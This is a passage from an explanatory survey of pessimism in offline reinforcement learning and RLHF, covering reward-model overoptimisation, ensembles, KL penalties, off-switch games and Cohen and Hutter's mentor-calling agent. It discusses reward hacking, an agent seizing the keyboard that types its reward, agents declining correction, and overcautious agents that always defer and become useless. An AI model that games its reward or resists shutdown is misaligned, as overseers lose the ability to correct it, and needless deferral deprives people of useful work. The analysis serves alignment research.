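The definition of positive bias does much of the work, because it already assumes that policies which stay inside the data are good ones. An owner can't check this without knowing the true reward. Li and colleagues do identify three situations that produce the bias:

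- An optimal policy produced the whole log, so the only way to stay inside the data is to act optimally.
- Longer trips are better, for instance because a supervisor stops any trip that starts to go badly.
- The logged reward differs from the true one but ranks the policies inside the data in the same order.

A log can protect against a reward that favours bad behaviour only if it contains almost none of that behaviour. Suppose operators avoided the lawn on 99 percent of a million trips. A robot that copies them crosses the lawn on 1 percent of its trips. But the log's 10,000 crossings are ample coverage, so a pessimistic robot whose reward favours the short cut crosses every time.

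### Either a good reward or a good log

Li and colleagues call offline reinforcement learning "doubly robust", a term borrowed from work on evaluating policies, because it can find a nearly optimal policy if either the reward is correct or the data are positively biased. For example, a reward that ignores the lawn does no harm if no logged trip crosses the lawn. If many logged trips do cross it, the agent can still learn to avoid it, provided the reward penalises crossing and the log also covers the streets well.

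By the same argument, deleting every unsafe step from the log before training should make an agent safe. Li and colleagues tried this on 16 simulated navigation datasets with safety costs. ATAC stayed within the cost limit on 9 of them, while the best specialised safety algorithm for each dataset did so on 7. But on two tasks where a car drives in circles, ATAC's cost was more than five times the limit, so deleting unsafe steps does not guarantee safe behaviour in practice.

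This method needs someone to label the unsafe steps, and the wrong-reward experiments also relied on knowledge of the true objective. Li and colleagues deleted the falls, which required knowing that falling was bad. A recorded fall counts as a permanent state inside the data, so an agent could otherwise have stayed inside the data by falling over. They also changed Meta-World so that an attempt ended when it succeeded. Otherwise, all attempts would have lasted 500 steps, and the data would generally have had no positive bias.

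The researchers also used the true reward for tuning. For every algorithm except the Decision Transformer, they tried up to four levels of pessimism on each dataset and each wrong reward, and kept the level that scored best under the true reward. The settings chosen for ATAC ranged from 0.1 to 100. The results therefore show that a good setting often existed, but not that an owner could have found it without knowing the true reward.

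### When the log records bad habits

Staying near the data preserves bad conduct in the log as well as good. Suppose the operators always delivered to the richer north side of town first. The owner decides this is unfair and gives the robot 1 point for starting in the south and 0 for starting in the north. No logged trip starts in the south, so a coverage penalty above 1 makes the robot keep starting in the north, even though its reward is now correct. Double robustness doesn't help because the log doesn't cover the best policy.

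Li and colleagues warn that offline learning can preserve racial or gender bias in this way, and that new reward labels will not easily correct it. The owner would have to add trips that start in the south to the data, or make the robot less cautious about such trips.

Broader data would solve that problem but weaken the protection against a wrong reward. With the true reward, ATAC scored 84.8 on hopper-medium and 101.5 on hopper-medium-replay, which records many different policies. With the reversed reward, it scored 91.5 and 48.1, respectively. The broader dataset contains more ways to stay upright, and the agent relies on the reward to choose among them. The datasets also differ in size, so breadth may not explain the whole difference.

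An owner who trusts the reward should therefore want varied data, but a narrow log of behavior that people have checked may be safer if the owner doubts the reward. If the parcel robot's owner adds experimental trips across the lawn to give the robot more options, staying near the data no longer protects the grass.

### What a benchmark score proves

If a policy trained on zeros scores 94 on hopper-medium, a score of 85 with the true reward is little evidence that an algorithm is good at using rewards. Li and colleagues recommend training on wrong rewards as a control, and they estimate a dataset's positive bias as

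best possible score / (best possible score − lowest score with a wrong reward)

If the best possible score is 100, ATAC's results give about 12 for hopper-medium and 1.7 for halfcheetah-medium-expert.

Length bias may also explain part of the benefit of caution in Ni and colleagues' penalty experiment. The penalty helped most on hopper-medium and hopper-random, and both have a strong length bias. It may have raised scores there partly by keeping the hopper upright, not just by correcting errors in the model.

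Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, had already found that many D4RL tasks hardly depend on the reward. They used an algorithm that copies logged actions and gives more weight to the better ones. On halfcheetah-medium, its return was 4,096 with the true rewards and 3,898 with every reward set to zero. On a maze task, the log contains trips to random destinations, so an agent that stays near the log still needs the reward to choose a destination. Setting the rewards to zero there reduced the return from 134.6 to 34.5, below the 44.8 of a random policy.

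A small gap between true and wrong rewards can also mean that the algorithm failed with both. On halfcheetah-expert, Shin and colleagues measured returns of 468 with true rewards and 493 with all-zero rewards, but D4RL's reference expert earns over 12,000.

Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, built datasets on which the reward should matter more. They also used Meta-World, but their main datasets contained everything a learner tried during training. In a box-closing task, IQL succeeded in 93 percent of attempts with the true reward and in 10 percent with a standard reward model trained on 500 comparisons. In a drawer-opening task, the figures were 100 and 98 percent, so using the reward model made little difference. Even in a benchmark built for this purpose, each task therefore needs to be checked to see whether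 the reward matters.

Recent results also show that a method can perform well without using rewards. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026) compared ten algorithms on 114 datasets. The best overall method for continuous movement was ACT, which copies short sequences of logged actions and ignores rewards. On Atari video games, the best method copied only the highest-scoring episodes, and plain copying came second.

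However, the scoring favours copying. Omi and colleagues define a score of 1 as the average return in the log, so a policy that reproduces the log gets about 1, and one of their two summary measures gives no credit for scoring above 1. The winner also depends on the choice of datasets. It differed from the overall winner in about 24 percent of random selections of 12 movement datasets.

Researchers have run a similar control on language models. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model from Alibaba, with random rewards raised its accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. These models learn from answers they generate during training, not from a fixed log, so coverage pessimism can't explain the gain. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes three competing explanations: a detail of the training algorithm that strengthens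 the model's existing habits, leaked test questions, and the strength of the original model.

There is direct evidence of leakage. The Qwen model could complete 54.6 percent of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60 percent of each, while a Llama model completed 3.8 percent. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found that training on wrong rewards made the model better at predicting the answers but worse at predicting the questions, which suggests that it was recalling memorised answers. The gains from wrong rewards are also unreliable. In experiments described in *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), random rewards gave no consistent improvement and sometimes made reasoning worse. *Checking the Checkers* reports that only correct rewards produced stable gains on a benchmark without leaked questions.

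## When the reward is learned from human comparisons

A program can mark a maths answer right or wrong, but most requests to a language model have no answer key. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers instead show people two answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and fit a reward model that predicts these choices. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

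The parcel robot's owner could do the same by showing residents recordings of two trips and asking which they prefer. If the trips differ in how much lawn the robot crosses, the choices will show whether people mind. Some of the doubt about the objective then comes from gaps in the data, which more comparisons can reduce. But if no recording shows the robot in a flower bed, the reward model's score for flower beds is a guess.

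### From choices to scores

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If A's score is 1 point higher than B's, people should choose A 73 percent of the time. If it is 2 points higher, they should choose A 88 percent of the time. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as likely as possible.

Only differences between scores matter, so we can't learn the value of a feature from the comparisons if both answers in every pair have the same amount of it. If every recorded trip crosses ten metres of lawn, the residents' choices give no information about the value of the lawn. Similarly, in inverse reward design, a training world without lava gave no information about the value of lava.

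The formula also treats a split vote as a small difference in quality. If 60 percent of residents choose the trip that spares the lawn and 40 percent choose the faster one, the fitted difference is ln(60/40), or about 0.4 points. A million votes would make this figure very precise, even if every resident felt strongly about their choice. More comparisons don't reduce uncertainty about whose wishes the objective should reflect.

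### When the score rises and quality falls

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the user gets the one with the highest score. Suppose one answer in a thousand is worthless but outscores all the others because of a feature the reward model overrates, such as a confident tone. The chance of picking such an answer is about 1 percent with 10 samples, 10 percent with 100, and 63 percent with 1,000. Drawing more samples therefore makes the result worse, even though the reward model is accurate on 99.9 percent of answers.

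Overoptimisation occurs when the learned score keeps rising while true quality falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it by using a large "gold" reward model in place of people. The gold model labelled the comparisons used to train smaller proxy models and scored the final answers. Quality rose at first as the policy moved away from the starting model, then fell.

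They measured the distance moved by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the new policy's answers, of the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one. Best-of-n sampling has a KL divergence of about ln n − (n − 1)/n, or 0.6 for 4 samples and 5.2 for 512. If d is the square root of the divergence, the gold score under reinforcement learning follows

gain = d(α − β ln d)

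where α and β depend on the reward model and its data. On this curve, the gain disappears at e² times the KL divergence of the peak, or about 7.4 times. Larger policies gained less from the training but overoptimised by about the same amount.

Overoptimisation also happens without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a policy on the comparisons themselves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits DPO and similar methods when quality is measured by GPT-4's judgements. Correcting for answer length did not fix the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

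### Lower confidence bounds on the learned reward

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, apply coverage pessimism to the reward itself. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. If θ̂ is the fitted list of weights and φ the average features of a policy's answers, the policy's pessimistic value is

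θ̂·(φ − v) − f · √((φ − v)ᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹(φ − v))

Here Σ averages the products of feature differences over all compared pairs, and λ is a small constant that keeps the inverse finite. The margin f shrinks roughly as √(k/n) for k features and n comparisons. The penalty has the same form as the one in pessimistic value iteration, but coverage now depends on how the compared answers differ.

The vector v holds the features of a reference answer. Changing v changes the penalty but not which policy has the highest fitted reward. Comparisons can show that one answer is better than another without showing how good either is, so a penalty measured from zero can be very large. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common features in the data as the reference.

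With high probability, the chosen policy loses at most a constant times the best policy's own penalty. As with the earlier coverage bounds, the comparisons don't have to cover bad answers. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four actions where a policy that simply maximises the fitted reward has an expected loss of at least 0.1, however large the number of comparisons n is. The pessimistic policy's loss in that problem shrinks as 1/√n.

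A smaller example shows how the plain method goes wrong. Suppose people compared answer A with a standard answer 10,000 times and chose A in 73 percent of cases. They compared answer B with the standard once and happened to choose B. The fitted score for A is 1 point above the standard, while the score for B is as high as the model allows, because B won its only comparison. The plain method picks B, and further comparisons of A won't change that.

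The guarantee is loose when answers differ greatly in quality. Its margin contains a factor of 2 + eˢ + e⁻ˢ, where s bounds the size of the scores, and this factor is about 150 when s is 5. If one answer is much better than another, nearly everyone chooses it, so it is hard to estimate from the votes how much better it is.

### Ensembles scored by their minimum or spread

As with value networks, researchers can train several reward models and treat their disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways to combine the models' scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus λ times the variance. The example below applies each rule to three invented answers, with λ = 0.5.

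| Answer | Scores from five models | True quality | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 4, 4, 4, 4, −1 | −1 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| C | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The mean ranks B above A, but both cautious rules rank A above B because one model penalises B's flaw. If C is available, it ranks first under all three rules.

Coste and colleagues trained five reward models that differed only in their random seeds, used them to pick the best of up to 12,500 answers, and judged the results with a larger gold model. Compared with a single reward model, ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30 percent with clean labels and about 75 percent when a quarter of the labels were wrong. With wrong labels, quality still declined after a point when the models' scores were averaged, but not under the two cautious rules.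 But all three rules achieved gains of roughly this size, so much of the benefit probably came from averaging out individual errors rather than from caution.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) studied where an ensemble's members come from. They pretrained a language model five times with different seeds and fine-tuned each copy five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. These models had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test pairs, but on both tasks with human comparisons, two models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best.

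Ensembles of reward models from different pretraining runs worked better than ensembles whose members shared one, and both beat single models. Taking the minimum was worse than using the mean, the median or the mean minus the standard deviation. Combining scores also requires the models to share a zero point. The Bradley–Terry formula depends only on differences between scores, so one model may score every answer to a prompt 10 points higher than another does, which makes the minimum meaningless. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a training term that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

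### Staying close to the starting model

The most common safeguard in RLHF is a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Training maximises

average learned reward − λ × KL(new policy, starting model)

Zhu and colleagues justify the penalty as a rough form of pessimism, because it keeps the policy among answers that the data cover. But the penalty depends only on how far the policy has moved from the starting model, not on how reliable the reward model is for the answers the policy now gives. Eisenstein and colleagues add that people usually compared answers from some other model, so staying near the starting model doesn't guarantee good coverage.

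Gao and colleagues found that the penalty did not measurably improve the gold score at any given distance, so in their experiments it was little better than stopping training earlier. Coste and colleagues found that a penalty weight of 0.2 prevented overoptimisation with a single reward model but lowered quality considerably. With a cautious ensemble, a weight of 0.01 was enough and barely lowered quality.

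How far the policy should move depends on how many comparisons people have made. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a limit for a simple model in which the quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The average gain over the starting model is at most

σ√(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

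where K is the KL divergence the policy may use, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the fraction of all answers that suit a given prompt. The limit on data arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the policy knows nothing about the quality of any other.

If p is 0.01, for example, 10,000 comparisons support a KL divergence of about 5.3 and a gain of at most 3.3σ. A million comparisons support a divergence of about 9.9 and a gain of at most 4.5σ, so a hundred times as much data raises the limit on the gain by only 37 percent. A larger divergence than the data support adds risk without raising that limit.

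Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest proxy model, a curve in √(ln M) explained 99.2 percent of the variation in the best gold score, compared with 80.3 percent for √M. A curve in ln M explained 99.0 percent, so this test supports slow growth more clearly than it supports the exact formula.

### Caution when choosing among sampled answers

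A developer can also apply pessimism after training, when choosing among sampled answers. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, show that the loss from best-of-N sampling has a bound of the form

C/N + √(N · ε²)

ignoring constants and logarithms. C measures how well the starting model covers good answers, and ε² is the reward model's average squared error on the starting model's answers. A larger N makes it likelier that the sample contains a good answer, but also that it contains one that the reward model badly overrates. If one answer in a thousand is overrated by 1 point, ε² is 0.001 and the second term reaches 1 at N = 1,000.

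Their alternative multiplies each answer's original probability by

max(0, (score − c)/β)

where β sets the strength of the caution and c makes the new probabilities add up to 1. This is the best policy under a penalty called the chi-squared divergence, which grows with the square of the probability ratio. A KL penalty leads to a factor of exp(score/β) instead, which rises much faster.

Suppose that out of a thousand answers, 999 score 0.5 and one flawed answer scores 1. At β = 0.1, the chi-squared rule picks the flawed answer 0.6 percent of the time and the KL rule picks it 13 percent of the time. Best-of-N picks it almost every time once N is large. The KL rule's higher rate shows the weakness that Jiang and Xie noted in penalties based on logarithms.

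With a well-chosen β, the loss under the chi-squared rule is on the order of √(C · ε²), and in general no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. For C = 10 and ε² = 0.0001, the loss is about 0.03, compared with 0.1 for best-of-N at its best N. Choosing the ideal β requires knowing C and ε, but for any fixed β the guarantee does not get worse as N grows.

The same rule would also pick the rare answer only 0.6 percent of the time if it really were the best. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, criticise the method as too conservative for this reason, because it treats all unusual answers alike. They subtract a separate penalty from each answer's score:

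learned score − λ · ‖P(answer) − T(answer)‖²

T is the output of an inner layer of the reward model, and P is a small network trained on typical answers to predict T. A large prediction error suggests that the answer is unfamiliar. P was trained on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and tested on GSM8K and two harder benchmarks. The table gives accuracy in percent, at the best N and at N = 512.

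| Selection rule | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned score alone | 79.3 / 71.5 | 11.5 / 8.5 | 17.3 / 1.7 |
| Score minus penalty | 82.6 / 81.1 | 12.3 / 10.1 | 18.5 / 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 / 80.3 | 13.6 / 11.9 | 22.9 / 22.1 |

On GSM8K, caution raised accuracy at N = 512 by almost 10 points and also improved the best accuracy. On the harder benchmarks, the best rule ignored the learned score and picked the most familiar answer. The reward model was evidently so poor there that giving its score any weight lowered accuracy.

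Part of the gain may come from formatting. In one example from Yu and colleagues, the reward model favoured a long, wrong answer that ignored the required format, while the penalty favoured a short, correct one that followed it. The penalty worked less well when P was a larger network that predicted T more accurately, because such a network also predicts T well on unfamiliar answers.

### Errors that everyone shares

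In the table of invented scores, every rule chose answer C because all five models overrated it by the same amount. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that nobody can detect such an error from the scores alone. Write each model's score as

score = true quality + error

If we add any amount h to an answer's true quality and subtract h from every model's error, the scores and the disagreement between them stay the same. A high score that all the models share may therefore mean a good answer or a mistake they all make.

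Disagreement can even be lowest when the danger is greatest. If J models have errors with variance σ² and correlation ρ, then

variance of the average error = σ²(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

expected disagreement = σ²(1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J

If five reward models have independent errors with variance σ², the error of their average has variance 0.2σ², and the expected variance among their scores is 0.8σ². If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, these become 0.92σ² and 0.08σ². The average is then far less reliable, even though the models disagree only a tenth as much. In one test, Afrin and Shihab found that four real reward models were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones.

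They also compared the rules on 120 maths problems, with five reward models and 32 answers per problem. The mean picked a correct answer for 10.0 percent of the problems, while the minimum and a penalty for disagreement each did so for 10.8 percent, a difference of one problem. The language model was too weak for a sensitive test, since only 3 percent of its answers were correct. Even so, the ensemble did better than single models and overstated the quality of its picks less.

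Eisenstein and colleagues saw shared errors in practice. Ensembles did not stop summaries from becoming too short when the reward was for accuracy, or too wordy when it was for general quality. Assistants trained for helpfulness overused stock formats. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains this mathematically. Averaging removes independent errors, but not the mistakes that models fine-tuned from the same base can share.

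If the raters share an error, reward models built separately will all learn it. If the residents judged trips by speed alone, like the raters in the earlier example, each new comparison would only narrow the confidence bound around the wrong weight for the lawn. A penalty for moving away from the starting model helps only if that model already avoided the lawn. That protection is accidental, as it was when a log of careful behavior protected against wrong rewards.

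### Does early caution lead to more hacking later?

Developers often train a model on a fixed set of comparisons, then train it further on new answers scored by a reward model. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that more caution in the first stage led to more reward hacking in the second. They trained Qwen3-14B, an open language model, with DPO at three settings of β, which controls how strongly training keeps the model near its starting point. They then trained each version to answer GSM8K problems, using the average score of three smaller reward models as the reward.

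The measure of hacking takes the learned score and accuracy, each relative to its starting level, and adds up how far the score exceeded accuracy. It was 31.1 at β = 0.31, 43.0 at β = 1.00 and 145.8 at β = 2.38. If the effect is real, caution during offline training could make a model less safe once it starts learning again.

The evidence is weak. Three results can be ordered in six ways, so a perfect increase has a 1 in 6 chance of occurring at random. The smallest possible one-sided p-value from a permutation test is therefore about 0.17, although Sahoo and colleagues report a p-value below 0.05. They give one result per setting and no measure of how much results would vary across repeated runs.

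Their explanation also fits the data poorly. They argue that strong caution makes the reward models easier to exploit by reducing the variety of a model's answers, measured by entropy. But entropy was between 0.81 and 0.82 at all three settings, and it rose slightly in the most cautious version during the second stage. They also conclude that caution pushes answers away from the reward models' training data, but in their measurements the answers moved closer. The reward models did disagree more at higher β, with an average spread of 2.09 compared with 1.80 at the lowest setting.

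The proof contradicts the proposition that entropy never increases as β rises, because it derives a rate of change that is zero or positive, which would mean entropy never decreases. But the quantity in the proof is the negative of the KL divergence from the reference model, not entropy. The proof therefore shows only that a larger β keeps the policy closer to that model, as intended.

The experiment has two further problems. First, β also set the strength of the penalty in the second stage, so the three runs differed in more than their offline training. Second, the measure divides accuracy by its starting value plus a tiny constant. At the lowest β, the gap fell to about −3 million, which is what the formula would give if the first batch had no correct answers and a later one had about a third correct. Negative gaps don't count toward the measure, so the least cautious run may have scored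 well largely because it started from zero.

A better test would hold the second-stage penalty fixed, repeat each run several times and report plain accuracy next to the learned score. It would also need at least four values of β, because four results have only a 1 in 24 chance of falling in perfect order at random.

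## Asking for help instead of assuming the worst

In all of these methods, people give their judgements before the agent needs them. If the agent can instead ask a question when it is unsure about a choice, it no longer has to either take the risk or give up the benefit.

Suppose only two of the parcel robot's three routes are open: the streets, worth 5, and the lawn, worth 8 or −20, which averaged 5.2 at a 10 percent chance that the residents mind. If a resident tells the robot the truth before it sets off, it can cross the lawn when nobody minds and take the streets otherwise, for an average of

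0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 5 = 7.7

The answer is therefore worth up to 2.5 points. If the robot can choose only between the streets and a footbridge with a 20 percent chance of collapse, a perfect test of the bridge raises the robot's average from 5.2 to 8.2, so the test is worth up to 3.0 points. Unreliable answers are worth less. For the lawn, an answer that is right 90 percent of the time is worth about 2.0 points, and one that is right 60 percent of the time is worth about 0.4.

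The two answers differ more in value over many deliveries. A robot that would survive a collapse finds out on its first crossing whether the bridge holds, so the test saves it 3.0 points in total, however many deliveries it makes. Crossing the lawn never shows the robot what the residents want, so their answer is worth 2.5 points on every delivery.

A robot that follows maximin has no reason to ask. Without an answer, it takes the streets, so its worst case is 5. If it asks, its worst case is still 5, because the residents may turn out to mind. It wouldn't give up even a hundredth of a point to find out whether they do, so a cautious agent needs some other reason to ask for help.

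### Doubt as a reason to accept correction

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) derives such a reason from expected value. A robot can take an action, switch itself off, or wait for a human to either allow the action or press the off switch. The action is worth U to the human, and switching off is worth 0. She knows U and the robot doesn't, but it aims to do what is best for her.

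If she allows the action exactly when U isn't negative, waiting has two advantages:

gain over switching off = P(U > 0) × (average of U when it is positive)

gain over acting at once = P(U < 0) × (average loss when U is negative)

The robot's incentive to wait is the smaller of these two gains. For the lawn, measured relative to the value of the streets, the gains are 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 and 0.1 × 25 = 2.5, so the incentive is 2.5, the same as the value of the residents' answer.

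The incentive is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad, even if it is almost sure which. A robot that is certain of the objective has nothing to learn from the human, and if it expects her to make mistakes, it does better by deciding for itself.

Human error weakens the incentive for an uncertain robot too. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. They also work out the case of a human who errs mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to wait is

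σ² × (average increase in her chance of allowing the action per unit of U) − |μ| × (chance that she overrules the robot's best guess)

A designer could strengthen the incentive by making the robot less sure than its evidence warrants. In simulations, this reduced the value the robot produced, and the loss was steeper when it had more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to other beliefs and other kinds of human error.

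In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) argues that the result rests on strong assumptions. In one of his examples, an assistant called Rob can book a hotel for Alice that is worth somewhere between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5. If Rob misreads Alice's yes or no more than about 1.2 percent of the time, booking at once is better.

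Neth adds that an agent that gives extra weight to worst cases may refuse even free information, because the information might mislead it. Suppose the parcel robot knows it will trust whatever a resident tells it. If it asks, the worst case is that the resident wrongly approves the lawn route and the robot gets −20, whereas it is sure of 5 if it doesn't ask. Pessimism can therefore stop the robot from asking, even when doubt about the objective would give an expected-value maximiser a reason to ask.

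The human may also lack information that the agent has. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an assistant has some code for deleting files. The human knows which version of the operating system she has, and the assistant knows which version the code is for. The four combinations are equally likely.

| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
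|---|---|---|
| Computer has version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Computer has version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

Not running the code is worth 0. If the assistant always asks, the human does best by allowing the code only on version 2.0, which gives an average of 1. If the assistant runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code, the average is 1.75. It would be 2 if the assistant could tell her which code it had. But Garber and colleagues prove that a partial remedy, such as giving the human more information or the assistant less, sometimes leads the assistant to defer less often under the best policy.

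### Choosing a question about rewards

When many reward weights are uncertain, an agent also has to decide what to ask. In active inverse reward design, which Mindermann and colleagues developed from inverse reward design, the agent shows a person several candidate reward functions and asks which one leads to the best behaviour in a training environment. It chooses the candidates so that the answer should narrow the posterior as much as possible. In *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, Liampas (2023) has the agent ask each question in several environments and plan cautiously in the meantime. One version of the planner takes each state's average reward over the posterior and subtracts the variance.

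On 12-by-12 grids, the original method came close to the best possible performance after about 50 answers but never fully identified the true reward function. Liampas's version identified it after 10 to 30 answers, depending on how he grouped the environments. That version needed about 40 answers when later environments introduced new features.

While the posterior was broad, the cautious planner took very safe routes with much lower reward. The loss in reward shrank abruptly once the agent was almost sure of the reward function, which was also when an ordinary planner stopped making mistakes. The answers therefore removed the loss from caution at about the same time as they removed the need for it.

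In these tests, a program with access to the true reward function simulated the person's answers. Liampas notes that real people don't know their own reward function and would find it hard to judge a list of weights. The method may also ask more questions than it needs to, because it picks the most informative question rather than the most valuable one. In Regan and Boutilier's experiments, regret reached zero while most of the uncertainty about rewards remained.

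### An agent that can call a mentor

Questions about candidate rewards help only if somebody has thought of the right features. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, design an agent for dangers that nobody listed. It has a mentor, either a person or a policy known to be safe, who can choose an action on its behalf. At each step, the agent does the following:

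1. It updates the probability of each world model. A model predicts the next observation and reward from everything that has happened so far.
2. It ranks the models by probability and keeps the most probable ones until their total exceeds a fraction β.
3. It finds the policy with the highest worst-case value over the models it kept. Call this value Y.
4. It draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random, according to its beliefs. It then computes X, the value of letting that mentor act in that world.
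5. It calls the mentor if X is greater than Y plus a random positive amount, or if Y is 0. Otherwise it follows its own policy.

Suppose the parcel robot believes with probability 80 percent that the footbridge is sound. At β = 0.75, it keeps only the model with a sound bridge, so it crosses. At β = 0.95, it also keeps the model in which the bridge collapses, so its own policy is to take the streets. Maximin gives it no reason to ask for help, but the random draw can. The robot will sometimes draw a sound bridge together with a mentor who crosses it, and because that combination is worth 9 instead of 5, it may call the mentor. If the mentor crosses and the bridge holds, the robot can start using the bridge. If the mentor keeps to the streets, the robot learns to expect this and calls less often.

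The cut-off β depends only on probability. If the chance of collapse falls below 5 percent, a robot with β = 0.95 ignores it, whether the loss would be 15 points or 15,000. A designer therefore has to choose β with the worst possible harm in mind.

Cohen and Hutter prove three main results, assuming that the agent's models include the true world and the true mentor:

- The value of the agent's policy eventually at least matches the mentor's, and can exceed it. If the mentor flips a coin between an action worth 1 and one worth 0.5, the agent learns to choose the better one more than half the time.
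- The probability of calling the mentor falls to zero.
- For any event that is simple enough for the agent's models to recognise, a β close enough to 1 makes it very likely that the agent never causes the event for the first time. Only the mentor may do that.

The result about value compares how well the agent and the mentor would do from the agent's current state. A robot at the bottom of the river satisfies it, because the mentor couldn't do any better from there, so protection against irreversible harm has to come from the result about first-time events.

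### Avoiding harm without defining it

To prove that result, Cohen and Hutter imagine a twin of the true world that behaves identically until the event happens, then gives zero reward forever. The two worlds are indistinguishable before the event, so the ratio of their probabilities doesn't change before then. If β is high enough, the agent always keeps the twin among its models, and any action that causes the event has a worst-case value of 0. The agent will prefer any action with a positive worst-case value. If there isn't one, Y is 0 and the agent calls the mentor.

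The probability that the agent ever causes the event first is at most

(1 − β) / (c · w)

where w is the probability the agent initially gives the true world, and c is the twin's initial probability divided by w. Suppose w is 0.01 and c is 0.001. To keep the risk below 1 percent, β has to be above 0.9999999. If the mentor first makes every decision for a long time, so that w rises to 0.5, a β above 0.999995 is enough.

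This works without anyone defining "bad", because every event that is simple enough has a twin, including disasters nobody imagined. More complicated events generally have less probable twins and require a higher β.

In form, this is coverage pessimism, because the agent plans for the worst of the models that fit its experience. But the models also predict reward, and two models can match on every past reward but differ on what produces it. Cohen and Hutter give the example of an agent whose operators type its reward on a keyboard. In one model, reward depends on how satisfied the operators are, and in another it depends on which keys somebody presses. An agent that keeps both models has little reason to seize the keyboard, because doing so has a low value in the first model. They offer this as an informal argument.

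The agent is therefore partly protected against a wrong objective while the situation is new, but it loses that protection after hundreds of logged lawn crossings.

### What the mentor design leaves unsolved

The proof assumes that the true world is among the models. This assumption is mild if the models include every computable world, but then nobody can compute the agent's beliefs. A smaller set might leave out the true world, and then the proof would fail. In a forum post, *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, the paper's first author, michaelcohen (2020), suggests an approximation in which an adversary searches for a simple world model that fits the past but makes the agent's plan look bad. The agent's safety would then depend on how thorough the search was.

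The guarantee also depends on the mentor. If the mentor drives over a weak bridge and it happens to hold, crossing is no longer unprecedented, and the robot may do it too. In the off-switch game, the human approves the agent's plans. Cohen and Hutter have the mentor act instead, because people may fail to recognise a dangerous plan, even one so complicated that they would never carry it out themselves.

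The theorems also give no limit on how long the agent will depend on its mentor. The probability of a call could stay high for years before it falls, and the calls may continue even then. If the probability at step t were 1/t, it would approach zero, but the expected number of calls would keep growing, reaching about 14 after a million steps. Cohen and Hutter point out that no general bound on regret is possible in environments that may contain traps.

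The most serious objection is that the agent avoids good unprecedented events as well as bad ones. The first safe trip over the footbridge is as unprecedented as the first collapse, so a sufficiently pessimistic robot defers to the mentor instead of crossing. If the mentor never uses the bridge, the robot probably never will either. In a comment on michaelcohen's post, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah notes that an agent with a safe β might always defer and so be useless. In the post, michaelcohen acknowledges that it's unclear how useful the agent would be at that level.

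Cohen and Hutter reply that people often overlook patterns that are 99 percent certain given what they have seen. An agent with β = 0.99 could exploit those patterns and outperform its mentor without doing anything very novel. This is plausible for routine work, but the bound can require a β much closer to 1, as the example with w = 0.01 shows. Patterns certain enough to meet that higher threshold are rarer, and people are less likely to have missed them.

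### How many questions are enough

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, obtain explicit rates by assuming that an action the mentor considers safe in one situation is nearly as safe in similar ones. In their model, the agent tries to maximise the product of its probabilities of avoiding catastrophe at each step, so a small risk per step is not good enough. A robot with a 0.1 percent chance of disaster on each delivery has less than a 0.005 percent chance of surviving 10,000 deliveries.

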